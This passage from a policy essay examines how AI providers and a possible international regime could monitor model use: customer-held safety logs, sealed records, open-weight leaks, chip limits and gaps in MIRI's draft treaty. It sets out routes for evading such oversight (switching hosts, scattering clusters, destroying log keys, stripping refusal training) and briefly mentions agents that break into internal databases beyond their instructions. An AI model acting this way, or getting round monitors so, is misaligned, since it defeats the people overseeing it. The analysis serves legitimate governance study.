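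But a running count of refusals would catch this attacker without storing any text. Anthropic's other examples, espionage and extortion campaigns, are better reasons to keep text. The espionage group GTG-1002 split its work into tasks that each looked legitimate, so it may have produced few refusals. Even if Anthropic needs the text, it has not argued that it needs 30 days of it specifically, as Help Net Security pointed out in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

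Many regulated firms accepted the reasoning but still could not use the models. If Anthropic held their data, they would have had to tell their customers that another company had access to it, rewrite contracts, and satisfy internal rules on storage and audits. Some firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal files or drug-safety reports. Their own staff have the training and clearance to read such material, but an Anthropic reviewer checking a flagged conversation does not. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. ARC Prize also declined at first because it would have had to leave its secret test puzzles in Anthropic's records, but it later listed a score for the model.

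In August, Anthropic acknowledged that its rule requiring data logs would be unpopular and could hurt the business, "especially if competitors do not follow", according to a report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed a system for detecting misuse across requests while keeping zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's rule. Bloomberg reported a day later that Anthropic was working on a system similar to OpenAI's.

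On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would keep the stored records in the customer's own cloud account. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models in their own internal applications with no records stored. On Bedrock this exemption runs until 31 December 2026. For several months Anthropic allowed some business customers an arrangement it had judged inadequate in June. These firms were probably not spies, but a thief with a stolen key to one of their accounts would also have benefited from the lack of records.

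### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards since November

Anthropic opened the system to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. A request now goes through these stages:

1. Anthropic's live filters check the request, as they do for every customer.
2. Anthropic sends an encrypted record of the exchange to the customer's storage at Amazon or Google and deletes its own temporary copy. The customer holds the encryption keys and must keep the record for 30 days.
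3. From time to time, Anthropic's software scans the stored records for signs of a sophisticated attack.
4. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which lists the category of harm and the ID numbers of the transcripts but contains none of their text.
5. The customer's security staff look into the case and report back to Anthropic, with seven days to respond.

For customers on Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot see the related data. The September announcement mentioned alerts only to the customer, so Anthropic now learns a little more than the original plan suggested.

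Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), citing the product documentation, reports that the customer's own staff cannot read the stored records directly. The records can include Claude's reasoning, which distillers have worked hard to extract, and this may be why Anthropic restricts access to them. A security team would presumably have to match the ID numbers against the firm's own logs. An inspector would find 30 days of records at the customer's office that nobody there could open, and a list of alerts at Anthropic.

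Abdullahi lists what the beta does not cover, including uploaded files, the results of batch requests, and sessions of Claude Managed Agents. Those sessions run on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic can reconstruct them from start to finish. A customer who wants the privacy of the new system therefore has a reason to run the agent loop on its own machines, where Anthropic sees less of the scaffold.

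*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* also argued, before the beta opened, that promising employees can't see customers' text is weaker than promising the company's systems can't see it. Software has to decrypt the text to scan it, so customers have to trust that it looks only for what Anthropic says it does. At the time, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design.

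### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's system is based on the same idea. A customer with zero data retention keeps the text on its own infrastructure, and OpenAI is also developing a version in which the text is stored on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity and can act on those.

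The scheme does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and it has one exception. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so even for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as such and has people review them. Customers have accepted this exception, which covers a narrow category that the law defines. A regime that wanted a similar exception for prohibited scaffolds would have to define them about as clearly.

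OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September and publish a technical paper with it. By late November it was testing a more radical approach, private inference, which according to Metz would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its models process them. One way to do this is to run the model on chips that encrypt their working memory, so that the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip can also sign a statement of which software it is running, which the customer can check before sending anything.

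Private inference would undo much of what makes hosted access useful for oversight. Every call would still pass through the provider, but the provider would learn only its time and size. A safety filter running inside the protected area could preserve some oversight by sending out a label when it found something. However, customers would want to inspect that filter, and a customer who could inspect it could also practise getting past it.

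### When the suspect gets the alert

Anthropic's system suits a bank when criminals steal one of its keys, because the bank and Anthropic both want the misuse to stop. The system also looks for agents that exceed their instructions, such as one that breaks into an internal database, and the customer is the right party to tell in that case too.

Notifying the customer works badly when the customer is the one a regime needs to watch. A research group that was automating AI development in breach of an agreement would learn from a Safety Case that its activity had attracted attention, which transcripts had prompted this and what category of harm the software had flagged. It would then have a week to write an explanation. Under American banking law, by contrast, a bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the authorities may not tell the customer, because a warned customer would move the money.

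Anthropic says that its usage policy, live filters and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, including that of customers exempt from storage, and it can withdraw the exemption if it finds misuse. It can presumably also act on the alerts it now receives. But live filters check requests one at a time, and a prohibited scaffold can work entirely through requests that are harmless individually. The scanning software looks across requests for cyber attacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials, but nobody has set it up to look for ambitious scaffolds.

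A regime could have the alerts for its own category sent to an inspector and withheld from the customer. This would be a small technical change because alerts already go to more than one place, but getting customers to agree would be harder. The eight members of a banking security group who helped design the system wanted to settle "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look", and they probably did not have a foreign inspector in mind.

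### Comparing ways to keep the records

| Design | Where the text is | Who can read it | What an inspector could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text with the provider | Provider's servers | Approved staff; courts and governments that demand it; thieves | Nearly everything the customer sent |
| Records with the customer | Customer's cloud account | Scanning software; perhaps the customer | The alerts, and the text only if the customer cooperates |
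| Counts only | Nowhere | Nobody | Volume, timing, and which model and account |
| Sealed records opened on cause | Provider or a third party, encrypted | Nobody, until enough key holders agree | Counts for everyone, and full text for accounts under suspicion |

Having the provider keep the full text is the only design that would have let somebody read one of Land's judging requests and see how his puzzle solver worked. It is also the design that would do the most harm if its records leaked. The provider's store would contain working descriptions of the best scaffolds anyone had built on its models, including prohibited ones, and a thief or dishonest employee could copy them. Such records are already traded. SenseTime bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors.

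A customer that stores its own usage records and controls the encryption keys can make the records unreadable by destroying the keys. Anthropic's software would presumably detect that it could no longer read the files, and the company could close the account, but the evidence would be gone. To limit tampering, the provider could keep a fingerprint of each request, a short number calculated from the text that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. An inspector who later obtained the records could recalculate the fingerprints and find every change or missing entry. The inspector would still have to obtain the records, though, and a guilty customer might refuse to hand them over if the penalty for refusing was lighter than the penalty for the scaffold.

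Usage counts are much easier to protect, and a regime could keep them for years. It could use them to detect a sudden rise in automated traffic, but not to distinguish a bank's software maintenance from a research group's experiments. Counts can still reveal sensitive information. Anthropic traced distillation campaigns to particular laboratories partly from the timing of requests, which in MiniMax's case matched the company's product plans. A rival with the same data about an honest company could probably tell when it was rushing to finish something.

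Sealed records are meant to keep the text available without letting anyone browse it. The provider encrypts each record, and the key is split among several holders. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets one point on the line. Say the key is 7 and the line is *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The provider gets the point (1, 10), the regime's inspectors get (2, 13) and a court gets (3, 16). Infinitely many lines pass through any one point, so no holder can work out the key alone, but any two can draw the line and read off the 7. If all three holders should be required, a parabola is used instead, because it takes three points to determine one. Real systems use the same method with enormous numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which one holder's point gives no information about the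 key.

The American government tried something like this for telephones in 1993. Its Clipper chip encrypted calls, and two agencies each held half of the key to every chip, so that police with a warrant could listen. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that users could keep the encryption and disable the police access. Hardly anyone bought the phones, and the government dropped the plan. A hosted model avoids the flaw Blaze found, because the provider writes the record and the customer cannot interfere with it. But buyers may still avoid a product that comes with government access.

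The weak part of this design is establishing cause, because inspectors need a reason to open an account before they have read it, and that reason can come only from counts, outside tips or an automated scan. In the earlier example of a million accounts with 50 prohibited builders among them, the detector flagged about 10,000 innocent customers along with 45 builders. If a judge spent 20 minutes on each flag, one round would take around 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, and most of the records the judge unsealed would belong to innocent people. About 99% of accounts would stay closed, which is far better than a store that staff can search, but the judge would still unseal a lot of legal files.

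Enterprise Frontier Safeguards already has most of the parts of a sealed design, including encrypted records that neither side's staff can read and an automated scan that produces labels. It has no way for an outsider to open a record without the customer's consent. Its customers asked for it to work this way, and most of them have good reasons.

### Whether the cost is worth paying

One argument for accepting the loss of privacy is that providers already store consumer chats, so a storage rule would mainly affect businesses that have negotiated exemptions. American banks have to keep records of their customers' transactions, in many cases for five years, and most people put up with it. Deleting usage records after 30 days also limits what a thief or a court can get, unless a judge suspends the deletion. For anyone who shares MIRI's view that superhuman AI would probably be catastrophic,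 keeping sealed corporate records for a month is a trivial loss of privacy if it helps catch someone on the way to building it.

That last argument depends on detecting the builder from the records. A 30-day window would cover only part of a project that lasts for months, as Land's did, and a patient builder could spread the revealing steps further apart. If the true detection rate is much lower than the 90% in the example, a million customers give up some privacy for little gain in oversight. Bulk summaries of usage, like the ones Anthropic lets outside researchers study, intrude less on privacy but cannot identify anyone.

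State surveillance is the most serious objection, and it grows stronger as the technology improves. A system that scans every business's requests for signs of a cyber attack could scan for something else after a single update, and the customer might never know. Apple met this objection in 2021 when it announced plans to check users' photos for known images of child abuse as they uploaded them from their phones. Critics replied that governments would soon demand checks for other images, and Apple dropped the plan the following year. Splitting a decryption key among several holders protects people only if the holders are independent, which they are not in a country where the provider, the court and the inspectors all answer to the same party leadership.

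An agreement between rival countries has a further problem, because the businesses whose records matter most are the ones whose secrets a rival most wants. An American chip designer's requests to a hosted model might contain its unreleased designs, and a Chinese battery maker's might contain its chemistry. Neither government would let the other's inspectors read them. There is a bad precedent, since American intelligence used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s as cover for eavesdropping. Counts and alert labels would be easier to share, and each side might agree to unseal its own companies' records before a domestic court, though the rival would then have to trust that court.

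Some customers will avoid hosted models that keep usage records. Businesses turned down Fable 5 because a company they otherwise trusted would store their data for 30 days, at a time when they could use another good model instead. If every hosted model came with records that a foreign body might unseal, a hospital with sensitive files would have a legitimate reason to run an open-weight model on its own machines, and someone building a prohibited system could give the same reason.

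## What is lost when weights are released or leaked

The second step in the argument for hosted access is that every call passes through the provider as long as the provider keeps the weights. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines keeps all traces of its use there, whether they are a hospital processing patients' notes or someone building a prohibited scaffold. The French company Mistral AI kept the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, for less than a month after opening it to customers as a preview on its API on 6 October 2026. It published them on 29 October, as it had promised to do by the end of the month, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

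### Oversight after a download

Until the weights became available on 29 October, Mistral could have used any of the measures described so far against a suspicious customer, but none of them works against a builder who downloaded the weights that evening.

Because the requests stay on the builder's own computers, Mistral has no usage record and no account to close. Mistral also can't limit the rate of requests, because only the builder's hardware determines how fast the model runs. The builder's software may keep a log, but the builder can delete it. Hugging Face, the website that distributes the files, can count downloads, but the files from one download can be copied to any number of machines.

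A developer can make people apply before they download a model, but anyone who receives the file can pass it on, so Mistral cannot vet everyone who uses its models. It also cannot withdraw a model once people have copies. In June Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everybody in one evening, but if Mistral took its files off Hugging Face, existing copies would still work. Mistral presents this as an advantage, stressing that nobody can cut off access to open weights centrally, according to the-geek.ru's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами*. European customers who watched the June shutdown have good reason to find that attractive.

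Self-hosted copies of Mistral's model also lack the filters on its API, and Mistral warns that the people hosting them have to build their own safeguards, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). The copies do keep the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Mistral says that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests on average across three tests, the highest figure for any open model. But anyone with the weights can remove this behavior with further training. In 2023 a group of safety researchers did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

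Someone with a copy of the weights can also make the model more capable by training it further. *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Mistral trained the model for three more weeks between the preview and the release, and that its score on a test of coding agents rose from 28% to 41%. Few outsiders have the hardware for that much training, and an agreement would forbid most of them from trying. Still, a downloader can change both the model and the software around it, while a hosted customer can usually change only the software.

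### Leaks and theft

Mistral chose to publish its weights, whereas Meta restricted access to those of its first LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta gave them to researchers who applied, case by case, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices, but people kept sharing the files.

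Within ten days of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the model's smallest version on a laptop, and a Stanford group had spent less than $600 training that version to follow instructions. The Stanford group did not need the leak, but people who copied its method at home often did. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June to ask how the leak had happened. In July Meta released the model's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

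Even if Meta vetted each applicant sensibly, the risk of a leak grew with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is 63% with 100 recipients and over 99% with 500 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). A provider can limit the damage from a dishonest API customer by closing the account, but one recipient who leaks the weights undoes the vetting of all the others.

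In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a Mistral model called "miqu" online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. The copy carried a watermark, which can help a company identify who leaked a file but can't help it recover the file. Mistral had given the weights to customers because some firms will only use a model that runs on their own premises. A policy meant to keep a model hosted would have to forbid such arrangements as well as public releases.

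Theft differs from a leak mainly in that it may go undetected. A leaked model turns up on public websites within days, but a government that steals one has good reason to keep the theft secret, and overseers would go on trusting usage records that no longer covered all the use. In a 2024 study, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, listed 38 distinct ways to attack a developer to get its weights. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Mistral Large 4 is a file of about 1,050 GB, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second office connection could send out in under two and a half hours. The difficult part would be doing this without the provider noticing.

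If a state stole a copy of the weights and kept it to itself, that would in one respect be less of a problem for a regime than a public leak, because no one else would have the stolen copy. Other governments could still put pressure on that state if they learned of the theft.

### Open models for rent

Most people who use a very large open model don't own the machines to run it, so they buy access through an API from a hosting company such as Together AI or Fireworks AI. The host receives the same requests that the developer of a hosted model would, and it can store them, cap them, check who is sending them and close accounts. In principle, this restores all the measures available with hosted access, except that a company that withdraws the model cuts off only its own customers.

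However, the builder can replace the host. Many companies may offer the same weights, so if one cuts a builder off, the builder can move to another and use the same model with the scaffold's prompts and settings unchanged. A customer leaving Claude for GPT-6 would at least have to adapt to a different model. Hosts also have no obligation to warn one another, and some compete on how little data they store.

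A builder can also rent bare machines from a cloud company and put the weights on them. The cloud company then knows how many chips the builder rents and how busy they are, but it has no reason to see the requests sent to the model.

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, a post by the founder of Drupal, the web-publishing software, offers a useful way to think about this division. Its author supports open weights and argues that each party should answer for what it controls. The developer decides on training and release, the website that distributes the files decides what to check and display, and whoever builds a product decides which data and tools the model can reach and what to log. That works reasonably well for ordinary accidents, such as an agent that deletes the wrong article. It works badly for prohibited scaffolds, because the person who controls the logs and permissions is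 the person a regime wants to watch.

### What a licence can do

Some open-weight licences restrict use. Mistral Large 4's licence lets people use, change and sell what they build with the model, but companies that sell access to the model itself need a separate commercial agreement. IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) and menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* both describe this condition, which protects Mistral's own API business. A research group that ran a prohibited scaffold on its own servers would still comply with this condition.

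A developer could write a stricter licence that banned, for example, automated AI research. To enforce the licence, it would have to detect a breach without usage records, identify the offender, and sue in a country whose courts would take the case. Even if the developer won damages, the offender would still have the weights. Someone who stole the weights or downloaded a leaked copy would never have agreed to the licence. Meta's research-only licence bound the people who had applied for LLaMA, but the leak spread the model to people who hadn't.

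Licences do have some effect on established companies, which have lawyers and could lose customers. Mistral's condition also gives it a list of the hosting companies that have signed an agreement. A regime that required hosts to keep records could start from that list, though it would cover the most cooperative hosts.

### The chips that a copy still needs

Anyone who runs a large model needs hardware, which an oversight regime can look for. According to menow.fr, Mistral Large 4 has about 1,050 billion parameters. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the number of chips needed just to hold the weights depends on how much space each parameter takes up.

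- At one byte each: 1,050 GB ÷ 80 GB = 13.1, so 14 chips
- At half a byte each: 525 GB ÷ 80 GB = 6.6, so 7 chips

Both figures are below the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored. The draft was written to catch training, so it sensibly measures chips by their computing speed, not their memory. Other chips have more memory for the same speed, so running the model on them uses even less of the allowance. The capacities below are rough estimates based on the chips' peak speeds.

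| Nvidia chip | Memory | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips at one byte (total H100-equivalents) | Chips at half a byte (total H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 80 GB | 0.3 | 14 (about 4) | 7 (about 2) |
| H100 (2022) | 80 GB | 1 | 14 (14) | 7 (7) |
| H200 (2024) | 141 GB | 1 | 8 (8) | 4 (4) |
| B200 (2024) | 180 GB | 2.3 | 6 (about 14) | 3 (about 7) |

The published instructions for the model's predecessor, Mistral Large 3, are consistent with this kind of calculation. Its 675 billion parameters, at one byte each, need 675 GB, which is slightly too much for a server with eight H100s (640 GB) but fits easily on one with eight H200s. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists the one-byte version for a single server of H200s or B200s, and a half-byte version for H100s or A100s. For Mistral Large 4, news.at reports that all the examples in Mistral's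 documentation use eight graphics chips.

Storing parameters in half a byte means rounding them more coarsely, which can reduce the model's quality. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, recommends the half-byte version of that model but warns that its quality drops on inputs longer than about 64,000 tokens. An agent that resends its history with every step can easily pass that length, as in the earlier example of a 50-step task that ended with a request of 100,000 tokens. According to the guide, the half-byte version saves memory on older chips such as the H100 but runs no faster.

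The chips need memory for conversations in progress as well as for the weights, and 14 H100s would have only 70 GB left for that. The model must also run fast enough to be useful in a scaffold. Mistral Large 4 is faster than its size suggests because it uses only about 52 billion of its parameters for each token. Each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, or about 10¹¹ operations. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, enough for about 150,000 tokens. Real systems fall far short of this, largely because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. At 1% of the maximum, the cluster would write about 1,500 tokens a second, or 130 million a day.

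If one attempt at a problem takes 20,000 tokens, that is about 6,500 attempts a day. A builder who needed 459 attempts at a hard problem would have to wait 46 days under a hosted cap of ten a day. On 16 unmonitored chips the same builder would finish in under two hours. (This ignores the time the model needs to read its input, which for agents with long histories can be considerable.)

Larger projects are harder to hide. A group sending 200,000 requests a day, with 20,000-token answers, would need about 500 H100s at that efficiency, or about 50 if its engineers got ten times as much out of each chip. Both numbers are well above the limit. Monitoring hardware therefore still works as a crude rate limit after the weights are released. It restricts how much anyone can do in secret, but a regime cannot use it to find out what they are doing.

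Builders could get around this. Chips that train a model together normally sit close together on fast connections because they have to exchange data constantly, but the calls in a scaffold can be quite independent. Ten groups of 14 chips in ten towns could each run a copy of the model and send each other only text. An agreement could count them as one cluster, but inspectors would have to find them first. A builder willing to wait could also do without AI chips altogether. A large server with 1,200 GB of ordinary memory can hold the whole model at one byte per parameter, and might write up to ten tokens a second. At that speed the 459 attempts would take about eleven days, compared with 46 days under the hosted cap.

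To exclude the half-byte version by capacity alone, a regime would have to lower the limit to about two H100-equivalents, because the seven old A100s that can run it amount to little more than that. It would then have to inspect a great many university departments. Adding a limit on total chip memory would be more precise. A 500 GB limit would exclude this model and still let people own six H100s. But smaller models would fit under it, and developers keep improving them. The scaffold that won the ARC-AGI-3 competition's first milestone prize ran on a small open model.

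### A good substitute, a few months behind

Open models matter even to a regime that controls every hosted model. The second half of the fifth step is that a builder cut off by one provider cannot get a comparable model elsewhere. For builders who can use open models, whether that holds depends on how far those models trail hosted ones.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged the best models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber tasks was four to seven months. Two months after Epoch's estimate, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. In October Mistral claimed that Large 4 had come second only to Claude Opus 5.5 in blind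 comparisons of coding, ahead of Kimi K3. This is Mistral's own account of one test, and news.at notes that Chinese open models still lead on a broader index. The lag probably also varies by field, which a single average hides.

On ARC-AGI-2, a good scaffold gave a lead of about four months. Land's puzzle solver added twenty points to its main model's score in February, and a single hosted model had passed it by June. If other tasks followed the same pattern, a builder who moved a scaffold from the best hosted model to the best open one would get about the same performance as ordinary customers get from the hosted model alone. This is a rough guess, because puzzles suit scaffolds unusually well, but it suggests that cutting off a builder's hosted access would slow the work without stopping it.

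In the current market, that setback disappears within months, when the next open model arrives. Under an agreement that froze training, it might last, because hosted models would keep whatever lead they had on the day of the freeze. That would help the regime, but it would control only that lead, and scaffolds built on open models would keep improving with nobody able to see them. A freeze would be much more useful if agreed before a strong open model came out than a month after.

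Developers also distill hosted models to help produce open rivals. According to PPC Land, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, concedes in a footnote to his July statement on open weights that the company can often identify the accounts involved only after much of the copying has happened.

### The argument of July 2026

Kimi K3 set off a public dispute about this in Washington. On 20 July Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had repeatedly considered restricting Chinese open models. According to PPC Land's summary of the report, the ideas included putting Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist, and letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation had stopped each plan, but some of those officials had since left.

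Four days later, a group of companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which urged the government not to impose premature restrictions. It had 25 signatories at first, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, and 235 by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI held back at first but later signed. Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory that did not sign.

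The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. Competition among many developers and hosts would keep prices down, and customers would control their own data and not depend on one supplier. The signatories admitted that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still opposed a ban because defenders against cyber attacks need models as good as the attackers', and because closed models are not safe by default. Closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

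Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He mainly feared that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful models, a danger that did not depend on whether they published the weights. He also feared misuse in cyber or biological attacks. He thought open models might well be riskier there, because safeguards are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor, and released weights cannot be withdrawn. Even so, he wrote, stopping American businesses from using such models would achieve little, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He instead proposed keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

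The two sides therefore agreed that release is irreversible but disagreed about who gains from it. Amodei doubted that wider access always favours defenders. He argued that a capable model might help somebody weaponize a virus quickly with easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years even if everything went well. The signatories' argument is stronger for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it the same week, than for biology, where Amodei's example is hard to answer.

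Both sides had commercial interests in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Together AI and Fireworks AI, which signed, make their money from open models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed-model laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-model competitors. Amodei admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. His opposition to the ban is consistent with that.

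Neither side was discussing scaffolds, and their arguments change somewhat when applied to them. Amodei's point that a ban misses the bad actors is weaker here, because a company that automates AI research may be a legitimate business that would obey a rule. His remedy of testing before release is also weaker, because a test measures a model with the scaffolds that exist that day. If somebody builds a much better scaffold a year later, a provider can reconsider access to a hosted model but cannot undo a release. Testers would have to guess how much future scaffolds might add and leave a margin for it. That margin might have to be large, since GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same games depending on the harness.

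The post on dri.es says a government should block a release only if the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition becomes harder to meet with every release. If a government had tried to block Mistral Large 4, Mistral could have pointed to the Chinese models that people could already download. Whoever first released a model at that level had already made the decision for everybody else.

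An international agreement would also face considerable political resistance. Fortune (2026) observed that Xi Jinping, like the American companies behind the letter, favoured openness and opposed restrictions. The United States and China would have to lead an agreement, and a rule against releases would meet objections from the largest American technology companies and from China's own leader.

### Making open weights safer

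Amodei mentioned research that might make released models less dangerous, including work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training. Such methods aim to confine a dangerous subject, such as virus engineering, to one part of the weights during training, so that the developer can delete that part and publish the rest. A simpler approach is to leave the dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute tried this in 2025 with documents related to biological weapons. Their filtered models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such material, far more than a model's trained refusals usually withstand.

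The same researchers reported that a filtered model could still use the missing information if somebody put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Scaffolds commonly give a model documents it does not know.

Removing a subject from a model's knowledge does even less to limit scaffolds in general. Land's solver depended on models that could reason about a pattern, write a program and judge an answer, and a group automating AI research would need much the same abilities. A developer could not remove these abilities without making the model useless.

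## Who would control the providers under an international agreement

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers controls who uses the model, and shares that control with any government that can give it orders. An international body has no control unless governments agree to give it some. The sixth step in the argument for hosted access is that providers answer to the regime, but MIRI's draft would not require them to.

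### What MIRI's draft allows

Scher and colleagues want to stop large-scale training while letting people keep using existing AI services. Inspectors would check what the chips in monitored facilities were doing. They could install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, ask the operator to declare each job, and rerun some of the declared jobs to verify the declarations. They could also require slow connections between groups of chips, which would hamper training but not ordinary use. These checks would not identify a scaffold, because its calls to a model are ordinary use.

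Scher and colleagues stopped there because they thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. If somebody trained a model that could automate much of AI development before the agreement took effect, they write, the regime would have to control use as well as training, which they expect to be more invasive and much harder to verify. AI companies already watch for customers who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues do not know how thorough that monitoring is, or whether it would still work with more capable models.

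The draft places few restrictions on existing models. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained above its limit of 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many, so Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using them and try only to prevent large amounts of further training. None of the draft's fifteen articles prohibits companies from publishing the weights of permitted models. An appendix suggests that the United States and China work out common standards for open weights, but only for risks such as biological weapons.

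The limits on research come closer to covering scaffolds. They restrict work on better methods for training general-purpose AI. Where the regime prohibits that work, member countries may not assist it, for example by hosting it or supplying controlled tools. If a group used a hosted model to invent training methods, the provider's home country would probably have to stop it. A team that only improved a scaffold against a benchmark, as Land did, could continue, because the definitions exclude methods that leave a model's weights unchanged. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also restricts methods that make the "use" of AI more efficient, but it has the same exclusion.

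In their notes on testing, Scher and colleagues warn that a new prompting method could make an old AI perform much better on some critical measure, and they want the regime's technical staff to watch for this. But the article those notes accompany lets the staff order tests only of models that come out of declared training. The strongest models in the world would be those that companies finished before the freeze, and the staff could not order tests of them unless somebody trained them further.

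### What a regime would have to add

| Requirement | Closest provision in MIRI's draft | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The same duties on every provider | Each country prevents banned training and research on its territory | Duties on companies that host models |
| A definition of prohibited scaffolds | A research division that draws the line between permitted and prohibited work | Methods that leave the weights unchanged |
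| Inspectors' access to usage records | Inspectors at chip facilities, and auditors inside some organisations | Any right to see records or summaries |
| Matching of customers across providers | A division that pools countries' intelligence | A shared customer code |
| Cut-off orders and appeals | Orders to pause a training run, and a process for disputes between countries | Orders about a customer, and a hearing for that customer |

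The definition would be the hardest of these to write. A regime could forbid scaffolds that raise a model's performance by more than some factor, but OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one test by turning on two settings that few people would want to outlaw. A rule about purpose, such as a ban on automating research into training methods, is easier to defend and fits the limits already in the draft. Inspectors would still have to distinguish a prohibited project from a bank's project to train fraud detectors. They would also have to leave Land alone, even though someone else might later use his published design in a prohibited research system.

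The draft does allow quick changes to such a rule. If waiting would be a security risk, the head of the technical staff can change the boundaries of restricted research at once. The change lapses after thirty days unless the governing council approves it.

Access to records raises a different problem. Scher and colleagues propose that the technical staff pass everything they receive to both the United States and China. This makes sense for lists of chips, since neither government would trust an edited account of the other's data centres. But if inspectors also collected the text of customers' requests, the rule would give each government the other side's trade secrets, so the regime would have to exempt that text.

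Customers who are cut off also need a way to appeal. Under the draft, a country that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, but companies and customers cannot file complaints. A regime could borrow the thirty-day limit, so that the provider would cap or close the account at once but the order would lapse after thirty days unless a panel had heard the customer and confirmed it. A detector is likely to flag many innocent accounts, so the panel would need to be large, or the regime would have to reserve such orders for cases that reviewers had already examined.

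### The legal basis of the June 2026 order

The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had no such procedure. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for some kind of export. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did four days later. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but barred foreign nationals of every country. The department did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible.

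It is also doubtful that a provider exports anything when it answers a foreigner's request. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. But the department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not necessarily a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers, not its weights.

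The department could reply that access amounts to release because customers can use distillation to extract much of a model's ability from its answers. The essay in Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The rule about foreigners inside the United States does not cover object code, the version of a program that a computer executes, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has raised the possibility that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. But the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

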